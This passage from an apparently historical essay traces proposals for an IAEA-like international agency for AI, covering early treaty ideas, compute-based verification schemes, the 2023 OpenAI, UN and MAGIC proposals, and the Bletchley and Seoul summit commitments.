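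This is a more specific objection to inspection than McGinnis's. The inspectors in the story have permission to enter and may be competent, but they see only the programme their hosts have prepared. Iraq did something similar at Tuwaitha. The IAEA has since relied on wider access and intelligence tips, but these would not help much against twenty people with computers, who leave little for a satellite to photograph.

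In another speech, the Chinese project is large enough for American spies to find, and the president orders it bombed immediately. In a third, he cannot locate the project and orders a strike with a thousand hydrogen bombs, because his advisers estimate a 20% chance that a Chinese AI would wipe out humanity. A large project is easier both to inspect and to attack. A government that expects an attack therefore has reason to hide or disperse its work before any inspector arrives. The American team in Miller's stories, for example, works from submarines.

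The speeches are thought experiments with numbers Miller chose. His argument about fakes depends on the assumption that twenty people could build an AI capable of taking over the world. If the work needs thousands of people and a great deal of equipment, a decoy would be expensive and the real project would be hard to hide. McGinnis made the same assumption about small teams in his garage example.

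In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Brian Tomasik (2013) saw the same dangers but was more hopeful. Tomasik, of the Foundational Research Institute, a non-profit that studies ways to reduce suffering, expected governments to take over the most advanced projects eventually, because armies would not leave such a powerful technology in private hands. He thought this might help, because two governments can negotiate, watch each other and respond to broken promises over many years, while a dozen private developers could hardly coordinate at all. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is much easier when the players meet repeatedly, and governments could also agree on payments that make cheating less attractive. He recommended better verification, stronger international institutions and more research on how past arms races started and stopped.

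Tomasik's own evidence was discouraging, though. He quoted the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who had concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology it wanted and was able to build. Greenwood thought only a limit on the number of warheads per missile might have held back a Soviet programme. By 1990 he rated the treaty on medium-range missiles more highly, but it banned one use of existing technology and did not stop new development. Tomasik also quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, whether their government might prevent the creation of advanced AI. They agreed that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first.

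Tomasik cited the physicist Mark Gubrud, who wrote in 1997 that nations would have to give up some of their sovereignty "so as to permit intrusive verification". Tomasik suspected that the best hope was some form of global unification, since a single government would have no rival to race against. He added that the world should prepare arms control that could work among separate states.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, and his colleague Joel Pitt raised two further practical difficulties in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). AGI had no agreed definition, so lawmakers could not easily say which projects a rule should cover. Politicians would also probably not act until they saw an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. By then it could be too late, because the remaining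 steps to AGI might take less time than negotiating a treaty.

The two difficulties make each other worse. Before the demonstration, lawmakers lack both the will to regulate and a clear picture of what to regulate, and by the time they have both, they may not have enough time to act. An existing agency would lose less time than one that governments had to negotiate from nothing, which is why Hughes wanted his agencies in place before the threats appeared. Goertzel and Pitt's argument is therefore a reason to be pessimistic about a treaty, but also a reason to start early for anyone who thinks one is possible.

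### Wilson's body of experts

The most detailed plan of these years came from Grant Wilson, a lawyer who worked with the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank. In *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* (2013), he proposed a binding treaty on bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI. He considered bioengineering the only immediate danger of the three and AI a future one. He still wanted a single treaty because the technologies were beginning to merge and because negotiators could then add new ones without starting again.

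Wilson did not trust scientists to judge the risks of their own work. His example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European physics laboratory CERN, which some critics feared could cause a global disaster. CERN's own scientists assessed the danger and found no significant risk, and critics who went to court could not obtain meaningful outside oversight. The accelerator caused no disaster, but Wilson objected that the people who wanted to run it had also decided whether it was safe.

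Wilson's treaty rests on the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities may or should act against a serious hazard before science has settled how likely it is. Many treaties use a weak form of it. Under the UN climate convention, for instance, uncertainty is no excuse for delay, but that provision does not itself require states to act. Wilson wanted a form that requires action, and he wanted roughly the same rules everywhere because a disaster that began in one country would reach all of them.

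A "body of experts" would run the system, and it would work in this order:

1. The experts examine a technology and decide whether the available data give "reasonable grounds for concern" that its risk is above an acceptable level.
2. If so, every member state must take the measures that the treaty prescribes, which could include prohibiting the technology until researchers know more.
3. The developers must then rebut the concern before they can continue.

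For risks that remain impossible to estimate even after long study, Wilson suggested that the experts look at the worst case and require any precaution that costs little. For example, every superintelligent AI with direct or indirect control over weapons should have an approved failsafe mechanism. The example shows the weakness of the approach, since nobody knew how to build a failsafe that would hold against a system much cleverer than its designers. An inspector could confirm that a developer had installed the approved device but not that it would work, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about code that only looks modular.

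Wilson modelled the body's powers on those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could demand permits and reports, restrict products, set laboratory safety rules, ban a technology altogether and impose liability on violators even if they had caused no harm. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, government officials and representatives of civil society from different parts of the world, and some would need special training in the three technologies. The treaty's member states could overturn its decisions by a majority or two-thirds vote. The same kind of vote could amend the treaty for all members, as already happens with the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. No single country would have a veto, unlike in the UN Security Council.

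Under Wilson's proposal, laboratories whose work passed a threshold of danger would have to register internationally, give notice of certain activities and open their records to inspectors. They would also have to guard against theft, using advanced firewalls for computer systems. Laboratories that broke the rules would pay substantial fines, and governments that failed to regulate them properly would be liable for significant damage. Each state would also limit the number of such laboratories to what its regulators could effectively oversee.

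Wilson also proposed rules for individual scientists. They would undergo training, follow a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it, much as American lawyers must report serious misconduct to their bar associations. A committee could require them to remove sensitive details before publishing dangerous results. Disputes would go either to special "science courts" in each country or to an international court open to ordinary citizens, like the European Court of Human Rights. For certain activities, developers would have to prove to the court that the risk was acceptable.

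On paper, unlike the IAEA, this reaches all five steps of the scale, from information to punishment. It also answers Yudkowsky's complaint from ten years earlier, when he asked for one specific and enforceable regulation. A duty to register a laboratory and open its records is specific, and a court can tell whether a laboratory has complied.

The plan fits AI less well than biology. A laboratory that handles dangerous viruses needs special rooms and equipment, so regulators know roughly which ones to register. In 2013 nobody could say what made an AI laboratory dangerous enough to register, and Wilson left experts to set the threshold. His main example of a technology to monitor was the DNA synthesiser, which regulators could license, tag with an electronic locator and program to refuse dangerous sequences. AI research had no obvious equivalent, except perhaps computers.

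It is also unclear which states would join. States accept majority voting on ozone because substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals exist and the cost is modest. Under majority voting on AI, other countries could outvote a great power on a technology that its army wants. Wilson's treaty contains most of the powers that later advocates of an AI agency would ask for, but it does not resolve the problem of state incentives that McGinnis raised.

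### Barrat's partnership and Branwen's chip factories

James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, brought the idea of an agency to a wider audience in *Our Final Invention* (2013), a popular book about the danger of advanced AI. He suggested something like the IAEA that would work in partnership with companies. The IAEA signs its agreements with governments, which control or license the nuclear plants on their territory. Including companies makes sense for AI because private firms were doing much of the best research and had the experts and machines that an inspector would need. But an agency that depends on companies may be reluctant to offend them, and they can withhold whatever the partnership does not oblige them to show.

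*Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), by the writer Gwern Branwen, identified chip factories as something inspectors might be able to examine. The paper is mainly about whole brain emulation, a hypothetical way to create a digital mind by copying the structure of a human brain into a computer. Branwen argued that emulation would require enormous computing power, and that cheap computing power depends on the continuation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Each new generation of chips needs more advanced factories, which cost billions of dollars, so few companies can afford to build them. The factories are also impossible to hide and depend on a small number of specialised suppliers. Governments could therefore delay emulation by regulating the factories.

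This changes the garage argument considerably, because even a researcher working in a garage needs chips that cannot be made there. Chip factories, like enrichment plants, are expensive and rare, and an agency that watched them would not need to read any scientist's mail. The comparison is limited, however, because highly enriched uranium is dangerous in itself, whereas almost every advanced chip goes into a phone, a games console or an ordinary server. A regulator who slowed down the factories would slow down the whole computer industry, and the chips already sold would keep working. Better software could also let researchers do more with the same hardware. Later proposals for checking individual AI chips also rely on there being few factories, but try to avoid slowing down the whole industry.

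### The verdict of the 2013 survey

By 2013 there were enough proposals for a survey. Kaj Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reviewed them in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, published as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *Physica Scripta* in 2015. They reached separate conclusions on three points that later readers easily confuse.

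They thought governments were unlikely to regulate AGI in the near future, because mainstream researchers did not regard it as a serious threat. They did not mean that regulation would fail if governments tried it.

They generally favoured governments trying to regulate AGI. They acknowledged great difficulties and were unsure which kind of regulation would work best. But countries had successfully brought many other technologies under international rules, and they thought an arms race for AGI would be one of the worst possible outcomes.

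Relinquishment was the only one of the three approaches they rejected as unviable. It had the same problems as regulation, but worse, and they knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up a technology with so many uses.

Sotala and Yampolskiy also discussed how much surveillance regulation would need. They cited McGinnis and Miller, who argued that a group could develop AGI secretly far more easily than a bomb. They replied that advanced research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. This was a cautious guess, but it identified the premise behind most of the pessimism about inspection.

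### Bostrom and the Baruch Plan

The most influential treatment of the subject in this period was Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom favoured collaboration between projects, and if possible between countries, because it would reduce the pressure to hurry, spread the benefits more widely, and let researchers share ideas about how to keep an AI under control. Tomasik objected to the last reason in a later revision of his essay. He argued that rival teams would also keep their discoveries about capability to themselves, which would slow them all down, so he could not tell whether secrecy made the outcome more or less safe.

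Bostrom thought international control more likely if governments recognised the importance of an intelligence explosion in advance and could monitor every serious project. But he did not regard monitoring as essential. Without it, many countries could still pool their resources in one joint project, which might be strong enough to stay ahead of any secret competitor. Unlike the IAEA, which inspects work that others do, a joint project would do the work itself, and its members would see everything because they were part of it.

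His precedent was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 that Joy had also recalled. Under the plan, an international agency would control uranium mining and all dangerous nuclear activity, and the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would give up its bombs once the system was working. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment for a breach. Stalin rejected the plan. The Soviet Union had few allies in the United Nations and expected to be outvoted, and it was already working on its own bomb.

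The Baruch Plan would have created an agency with the power that the IAEA lacks. It failed even though only one country had the technology, the danger was obvious and the materials were about as easy to monitor as they would ever be. AI's materials looked harder to monitor and few leaders saw any danger, so a plan of the same strength would have had even less chance in 2014. The arrangements that followed the Baruch Plan were weaker, and they still took another eleven years for the IAEA, in 1957, and twenty-two for the NPT, in 1968.

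### Who dismissed an agency

Few experts in these years considered an IAEA for AI, though summaries of the period commonly say that they considered and dismissed one. Yudkowsky attacked review boards and bans, and the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper gave one sentence to a restrictive treaty. Goertzel and Pitt worried about the definition and timing of regulation, and Branwen wrote about factories. None of them examined a standing international inspectorate and explained why it would fail.

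McGinnis came closest to a dismissal because he doubted that international institutions could verify any such ban. In Miller's story, the president rejects mutual monitoring because both sides would fake it, but there two rival governments would monitor each other without an agency. Shulman and Armstrong listed the same obstacles but left open whether the larger benefits of an agreement might overcome them.

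Others rejected only bans. Kurzweil answered Joy by calling for responsible oversight, Hughes wanted regulation because he thought relinquishment was hopeless, and Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but ruled out relinquishment. Treating their objections to relinquishment as opposition to an agency reverses their position.

Only Hughes, Wilson and Barrat clearly supported an international body. Hibbard and Posner wanted national regulators. Joy wanted worldwide verification but did not say who should carry it out, and Bostrom preferred a joint project to an inspectorate. The supporters had no convincing method of inspection. Wilson's experts would have had to decide what was dangerous in AI without anything like the IAEA's table, which lists amounts of nuclear material in kilograms.

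## 2015 to 2024: large-scale training and the return of the IAEA proposal

In 2010, McGinnis wrote that AI research "can be done in a garage". Two years later, three researchers at the University of Toronto came close to doing that when they trained AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in AI, in less than a week on two graphics cards made for computer games. Over the next ten years, the leading models came to need far more hardware than a garage could hold. By 2023, scholars, politicians and an AI company were again proposing an international agency, and some of them could now name something physical for it to inspect.

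### From two graphics cards to a gigawatt

A model of this kind consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training means adjusting them repeatedly as the model processes examples. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers found that larger models trained on more data performed better in a fairly predictable way, so they kept buying more computing power.

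Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵. The GPT-4 estimate is 40 million times the AlexNet figure, an increase of roughly fivefold per year over less than eleven years.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would be about five times the estimate for GPT-4. Nvidia's H100, a specialised chip that many developers bought from 2023 onwards, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic figure is 4 × 10¹⁴.

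10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,900 years on one chip

2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ÷ 100,000 chips = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

Each chip draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the surrounding server, so the 100,000 chips need about 130 megawatts. This run needs an enormous facility, whereas Hughes had expected there would be none to inspect.

The largest sites are now much bigger than that. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. The record holder had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 by the following June. As of November 2026, the largest site by power was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its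 computing hardware could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego uses on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Epoch AI's researchers find these sites without any right to enter them. They study satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and sometimes estimate a site's power from its visible cooling equipment. They expect about 80% of their estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

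A satellite image doesn't show what the chips are doing, though. One data centre can run many jobs for many customers, and Epoch AI warns that smaller sites are harder to find. A developer who wanted to hide the run in the example could use 10,000 chips. The run would then take about 290 days and draw some 13 megawatts, well below the 100 or so at which Epoch AI normally begins to track an American site. Hiding the run would delay the developer by most of a year, a serious disadvantage in a race but perhaps not enough to deter them.

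Running a trained model also doesn't require a huge data centre. A single server can run very large models, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Anyone who steals or downloads a model, unlike someone who steals plutonium, can make as many copies as they like.

Training gets cheaper too. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate continued, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. The garage premise was wrong about the first model to reach a given level of ability, but it may be right about models that reach the same level several years later. An agency that monitors large data centres could give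 governments time to prepare for a dangerous ability, but it could not permanently stop others from acquiring it.

### Soft law and shared technology

The earliest proposal of this period, for an International Artificial Intelligence Organization, did not rely on chips or data centres. Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, first published it in 2018 and revised it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They worried about biased decisions, loss of privacy, autonomous weapons and a race in which developers cut corners, and they expected national rules on these matters to conflict.

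They thought violations would be hard to detect, especially for poorer countries that lacked the necessary experts. They also thought states would be tempted to cheat, since AI could change the balance of power between them. They wrote that strong collective oversight and enforcement would probably be indispensable in the long run.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed that their organisation begin as an informal forum, publishing recommendations, guidelines and standards that no state would have to follow. They thought that governments would refuse to hand over decisions touching on national security, and that nobody yet knew enough about AI to write lasting rules. They hoped the forum might become more formal over time, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade had become the World Trade Organization after almost half a century. By 2020 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development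 (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had both begun work on AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought an existing body might do the job better than a new one.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) focused on why a state would agree to limit its AI research. They asked whether the leader in an AI race could copy the NPT's bargain by sharing some of its discoveries with a laggard that gave up the most dangerous research.

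Their mathematical model has two players who do research over many rounds, with progress depending partly on luck. Most discoveries bring some benefit, but a few harm everyone. The first player to build "transformative" AI wins a large prize at the other's expense. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each player can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds.

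Money would work less well than shared knowledge in such a deal. A laggard that receives a single large payment can keep it and go on racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, and a laggard that expects this will refuse the offer. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to keep its word.

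The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard decides whether they can reach a deal. When small advances in AI are worth little in themselves, the leader can persuade the laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances are worth more and the final prize is large, the leader negotiates only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat. In some cases, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large.

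Stafford and Trager found that these bargains can survive when neither side can fully monitor the other. For instance, a leader who hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it, so it loses much of the discovery's value. They also noted that only nine of the about 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons have done so, which they attributed partly to help with civilian nuclear technology and partly to other causes, such as the protection of powerful allies.

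The deal enforces itself, so it doesn't need an agency with the power to punish. But the model has only two players and assumes they can measure research in units. Stafford and Trager suggested that the leader might simply hand over everything it had discovered up to a certain date. A government would find that hard to accept if the discoveries had military uses, as many in AI do.

### Baker on verifying AI training

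McGinnis had doubted that international institutions could verify even a ban on nuclear weapons. Besides the IAEA's record, Baker examined the inspections under the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow and the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. The best of these systems had no known major failure either, although few states had seriously tried to cheat them.

Baker then asked whether inspectors could do as well with AI, and limited the question to models trained on thousands of specialised chips. One possible rule is that developers must stop training a model once its skill at cyberattacks reaches a set level. Baker drew on a technical scheme by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which would work roughly like this:

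1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is helping to train.
2. The developer keeps records of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check that the snapshots match the records.
4. Governments keep track of chip sales, so that nobody can build up a secret stock.

This is verification in the strict sense, because the evidence comes from the chips rather than the developer's account. It also addresses Miller's example of a fake laboratory with twenty programmers, since a real project would need many chips that somebody had already counted.

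Baker compared the likely objections with ones that nuclear negotiators had overcome. Developers and governments would fear for their secrets, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their missiles. Baker roughly calculated that inspecting data centres would cost at most slightly more than nuclear inspections do. An AI inspectorate would have no precedent to build on, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The two superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before they allowed them for long-range ones.

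Each of these answers depends on preparation. Engineers would have to develop checks that are secure, affordable and able to protect private data. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly once they were willing. Baker also acknowledged that states worried less about AI than about nuclear war and would put up with less trouble to control it. Baker's argument therefore weakens McGinnis's premises about technology but leaves his premises about what states want largely intact.

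### The proposals of 2023

On 22 May 2023, six months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or computing power would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and control how widely developers released them and how securely they kept them. Altman and his colleagues thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this practical. Companies could start by following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law.

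OpenAI's "Governance of superintelligence" opposed requiring licences or audits for models below a high capability threshold, and said the risks of existing models were similar to those of other internet technologies. The international authority it proposed would therefore have had no power over anything OpenAI was selling at the time. It also argued that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying. Those trends would also make the proposed authority's job harder, since it would have to find a growing number of cheaper projects.

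The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, backed the idea three weeks later. He told reporters that he would be "favourable" to an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, which he praised for its expertise and its regulatory functions, "even if limited". But he added that only member states could create one, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. He also thought that detailed rules would soon be out of date because the field was moving so fast, and he announced an advisory body to do preparatory work.

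Scholars meanwhile tried to work out what such an agency would do. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four possible institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess the benefits and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for global warming.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor whether they did.
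- A Frontier AI Collaborative would build or buy advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computers and models they need to study safety, on the pattern of CERN.

Only the Governance Organization resembles the IAEA, and Ho and colleagues left open how far its monitoring should go. In the mildest version, states would report on themselves. In a stricter version, the organization would examine each country's regulators, and in the strictest, it would find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expected more intrusive checks to be harder for governments to agree on, partly because inspectors might pass secrets to an adversary. Automated monitoring could reduce that danger by checking a training run without showing a person its contents.

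They also saw a difficulty that the IAEA does not have. Uranium enriched to 60% is as dangerous today as it was ten years ago, but a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. An agency would have to keep revising which models it controls and which anyone may use, even though international standards usually take years to write.

Two months after OpenAI's post, the most detailed survey of the options still treated inspection as a distant possibility. In August, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, looked for a way to enforce rules without inspection. They borrowed the name International AI Organization for a body that would certify countries instead of firms or projects. Each government would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether its regulatory system met the international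 standard. Certified countries could then refuse goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries. Similarly, in civil aviation, countries can turn away flights from places that fail international safety standards.

This gets around the Security Council veto. A country that wants to sell abroad has reason to comply. However, the threat is weaker against a country with a huge home market, and customs officers can't easily tell which AI helped to design a car. The organisation would also depend on governments for most of its information about developers, and military AI would be entirely outside its reach.

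The most drastic plan came in October 2023, shortly before governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI safety summit. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international institution that alone would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other such development on their territory. Bostrom's similar joint project would have tried to stay ahead of secret competitors instead of outlawing them.

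Miotti and Wasil (2023) gave more detail in *Taking control*, which proposed two limits on training compute. Only MAGIC could train models above the upper limit. Developers training models between the two limits would have to show in advance that their models were safe, under the supervision of MAGIC or a regulator it had certified. The rules for models below the lower limit would not change. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, alerting officials and halting training or withdrawing a model from use. It would hold regular drills to measure how long this took.

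They set the upper limit at 10²⁴ operations, which they described as about the size of ChatGPT. Training GPT-4 had already taken about 20 times as many. At the speeds in the earlier example, 1,000 chips could reach the limit in 29 days while drawing little more than one megawatt, about as much as an ordinary office data centre. A cap this low would catch dangerous projects earlier than a higher one, but inspectors would have to watch far more buildings.

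| Proposed body | What it could inspect | What it could forbid |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Organization (2018 and 2020) | Nothing at first | Nothing at first |
| Superintelligence authority | Systems above a threshold of capability or computing power | Wide release and lax security |
| Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific evidence | Nothing |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | States' own reports, their regulators or, at most, large data centres | Nothing directly, though members could restrict trade |
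| Frontier AI Collaborative | Its own technology | Access to that technology |
| AI Safety Project | Models that developers agree to share | Nothing |
| International AI Organization (2023) | National rules and how well states apply them | Nothing directly; it could refuse a certificate, and members could then block imports |
| MAGIC | Training above the lower limit | All outside training above the upper limit, and any training or use in an emergency |

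Only the superintelligence authority and MAGIC would have direct power over a developer. Neither plan explained why the United States or China would submit to that power.

### The Chatham House objection

In June 2023 Chatham House, a think tank in London, published the best-known case against the comparison, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023). Afina and Lewis objected both to likening AI's risks to those of nuclear weapons and to governing AI in the same way. The world built its nuclear controls after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons could do, but Afina and Lewis saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a risk of that kind. They also thought talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing, especially to minorities and people in poorer countries.

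Their technical argument was that methods like the IAEA's would fail for AI. Inspectors can detect tiny traces of the materials a nuclear weapon needs, but AI is software with many ordinary uses. Afina and Lewis thought it would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially when developers publish their models for anyone to download.

The main reply, from Baker's work, is that training a frontier model requires large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count even if they can't detect software. Ho and colleagues similarly noted that overseeing data centres might reveal large training runs. Afina and Lewis acknowledged that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers, but they gave more weight to how widely people use the results. Their objection holds for published models, because no inspectorate could recall the copies. It is much less convincing for the training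 of new models, although the chip-based checks Baker had in mind were still at the research stage in 2023.

Ho and colleagues warned that some dangers of advanced AI may require international action before they appear, so the lack of evidence is a weaker reason to wait than it may seem. But even if Afina and Lewis were wrong about the risk, they may have been right about the politics, because governments rarely pay for inspectors because of a forecast.

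They suggested an international agency that would gather evidence, as the IPCC does, perhaps within the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body that sets standards for radio and telephone networks. They also recommended something like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the release of AI products, with audits, risk assessments and a gradual launch. The FDA can keep a drug off the market, which is more power over a company than the IAEA has over a state.

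### The UN advisory body's answer in 2024

Guterres convened his advisory body on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and its tasks included considering the functions, form and timeline of a new international agency. The United Nations published the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. In it, the members decided not to recommend such an agency for the time being.

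The members gave several reasons. After consultations around the world, they concluded that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far". Member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted to propose things the UN could achieve within a year, and they had concentrated on near-term risks.

The members also doubted the nuclear comparison. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of the equipment. The term "AI" has no clear boundary, and companies as well as states hold the most powerful systems. The IAEA's bargain concerned weapons that are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither. That is plausible for someone who adapts a finished model, but training a new frontier model was already very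 expensive and hard to hide in 2024.

They recommended five measures instead of an agency: a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, an international scientific panel, regular talks between governments, an exchange for technical standards, and help for poorer countries with training, data and computing power. None of these would give anyone the right to enter a laboratory or stop a project.

The members did list developments that might justify a stronger institution, including the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. An agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents and verify that states were meeting their obligations. Amandeep Singh Gill, Guterres's technology envoy and a member of the body, told reporters that the members were "not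 saying that we would never need something like that", as quoted in ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

The advisory body shared Goertzel and Pitt's worry about waiting for an "AGI Sputnik", writing that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge. It wanted the scientific panel to watch for warning signs, but the panel could only report them, and member states would still have to negotiate the agency.

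## 2023 to 2025: the summits, the safety institutes and their network

Six days after Guterres convened his advisory body in October 2023, representatives of 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the two-day AI Safety Summit. Over the next two years, this summit and the meetings that followed it produced declarations, promises from companies and a network of AI safety institutes, but no agency with inspectors. The institutes are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

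### Bletchley, November 2023

All 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), as did the European Union. They warned that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misuse them or because the models escape their developers' control. They were most worried about cyberattacks and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to write their own national policies, which could differ.

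The declaration sets no limits on models and no penalties. It also requires no reporting, so it falls short of even the first step on the five-step scale. Still, the United States and China both signed a text about losing control of AI in 2023. Ten years earlier, Sotala and Yampolskiy had thought governments were unlikely to act because mainstream researchers did not take the danger seriously.

On the second day a smaller group discussed testing. It consisted of ten countries, the European Union and the heads of the main Western AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. China was not part of it. According to the chair's statement in the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments recognised "their increasing role" in making sure that outsiders test frontier models before and after release. They would "plan to" work together on testing methods and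 share results with other countries where a developer intended to release the model.

Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement as non-binding and quoted Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, as saying that companies should not "mark their own homework". The UK Government presented the agreement as a move away from leaving the judgement of safety to companies alone, but this depended on the companies' cooperation. By late April 2024, three of the four developers that had agreed to open their models to the British institute before release had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The agreement belongs on the second step, testing, but it gave the testers no power to require access.

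Britain and the United States each used the summit to announce a national institute. The British one grew out of a task force the government had set up that spring, and its first job was to prepare to test the models due for release in 2024.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted together, produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies accepted them on the first day. They included the leading American developers, Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, sets out a procedure that each company promised to follow:

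1. The company assesses the risks of its frontier models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it.
3. It explains how it will keep the risk below those thresholds.
4. If it cannot do so, it does not develop or release the model at all.

Each company also promised to publish a safety framework explaining all this before the next summit, in Paris.

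The fourth promise leaves the power to stop a project, the top step of the scale, with the developer itself. Suppose a company decides that releasing a model that gives real help to someone making a biological weapon would be intolerable. The company chooses the test, judges whether the model has passed the threshold, and decides whether its filters have brought the risk back down. It should take outside evaluations into account "as appropriate", and it must explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

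The commitments therefore belong on the third step, setting standards, with the companies writing their own. They also add a little to the first step, because companies agreed to publish their frameworks and to give their home governments, as appropriate, details too sensitive to publish. The commitments include no verification. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that other regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

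It is at least easy to check whether a company has published a framework. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, kept a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early version included frameworks from ten of the original sixteen companies, although xAI's was only a draft. Of the other six, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing of the kind. Those four faced no penalty. METR stressed that listing a framework did not mean endorsing its content.

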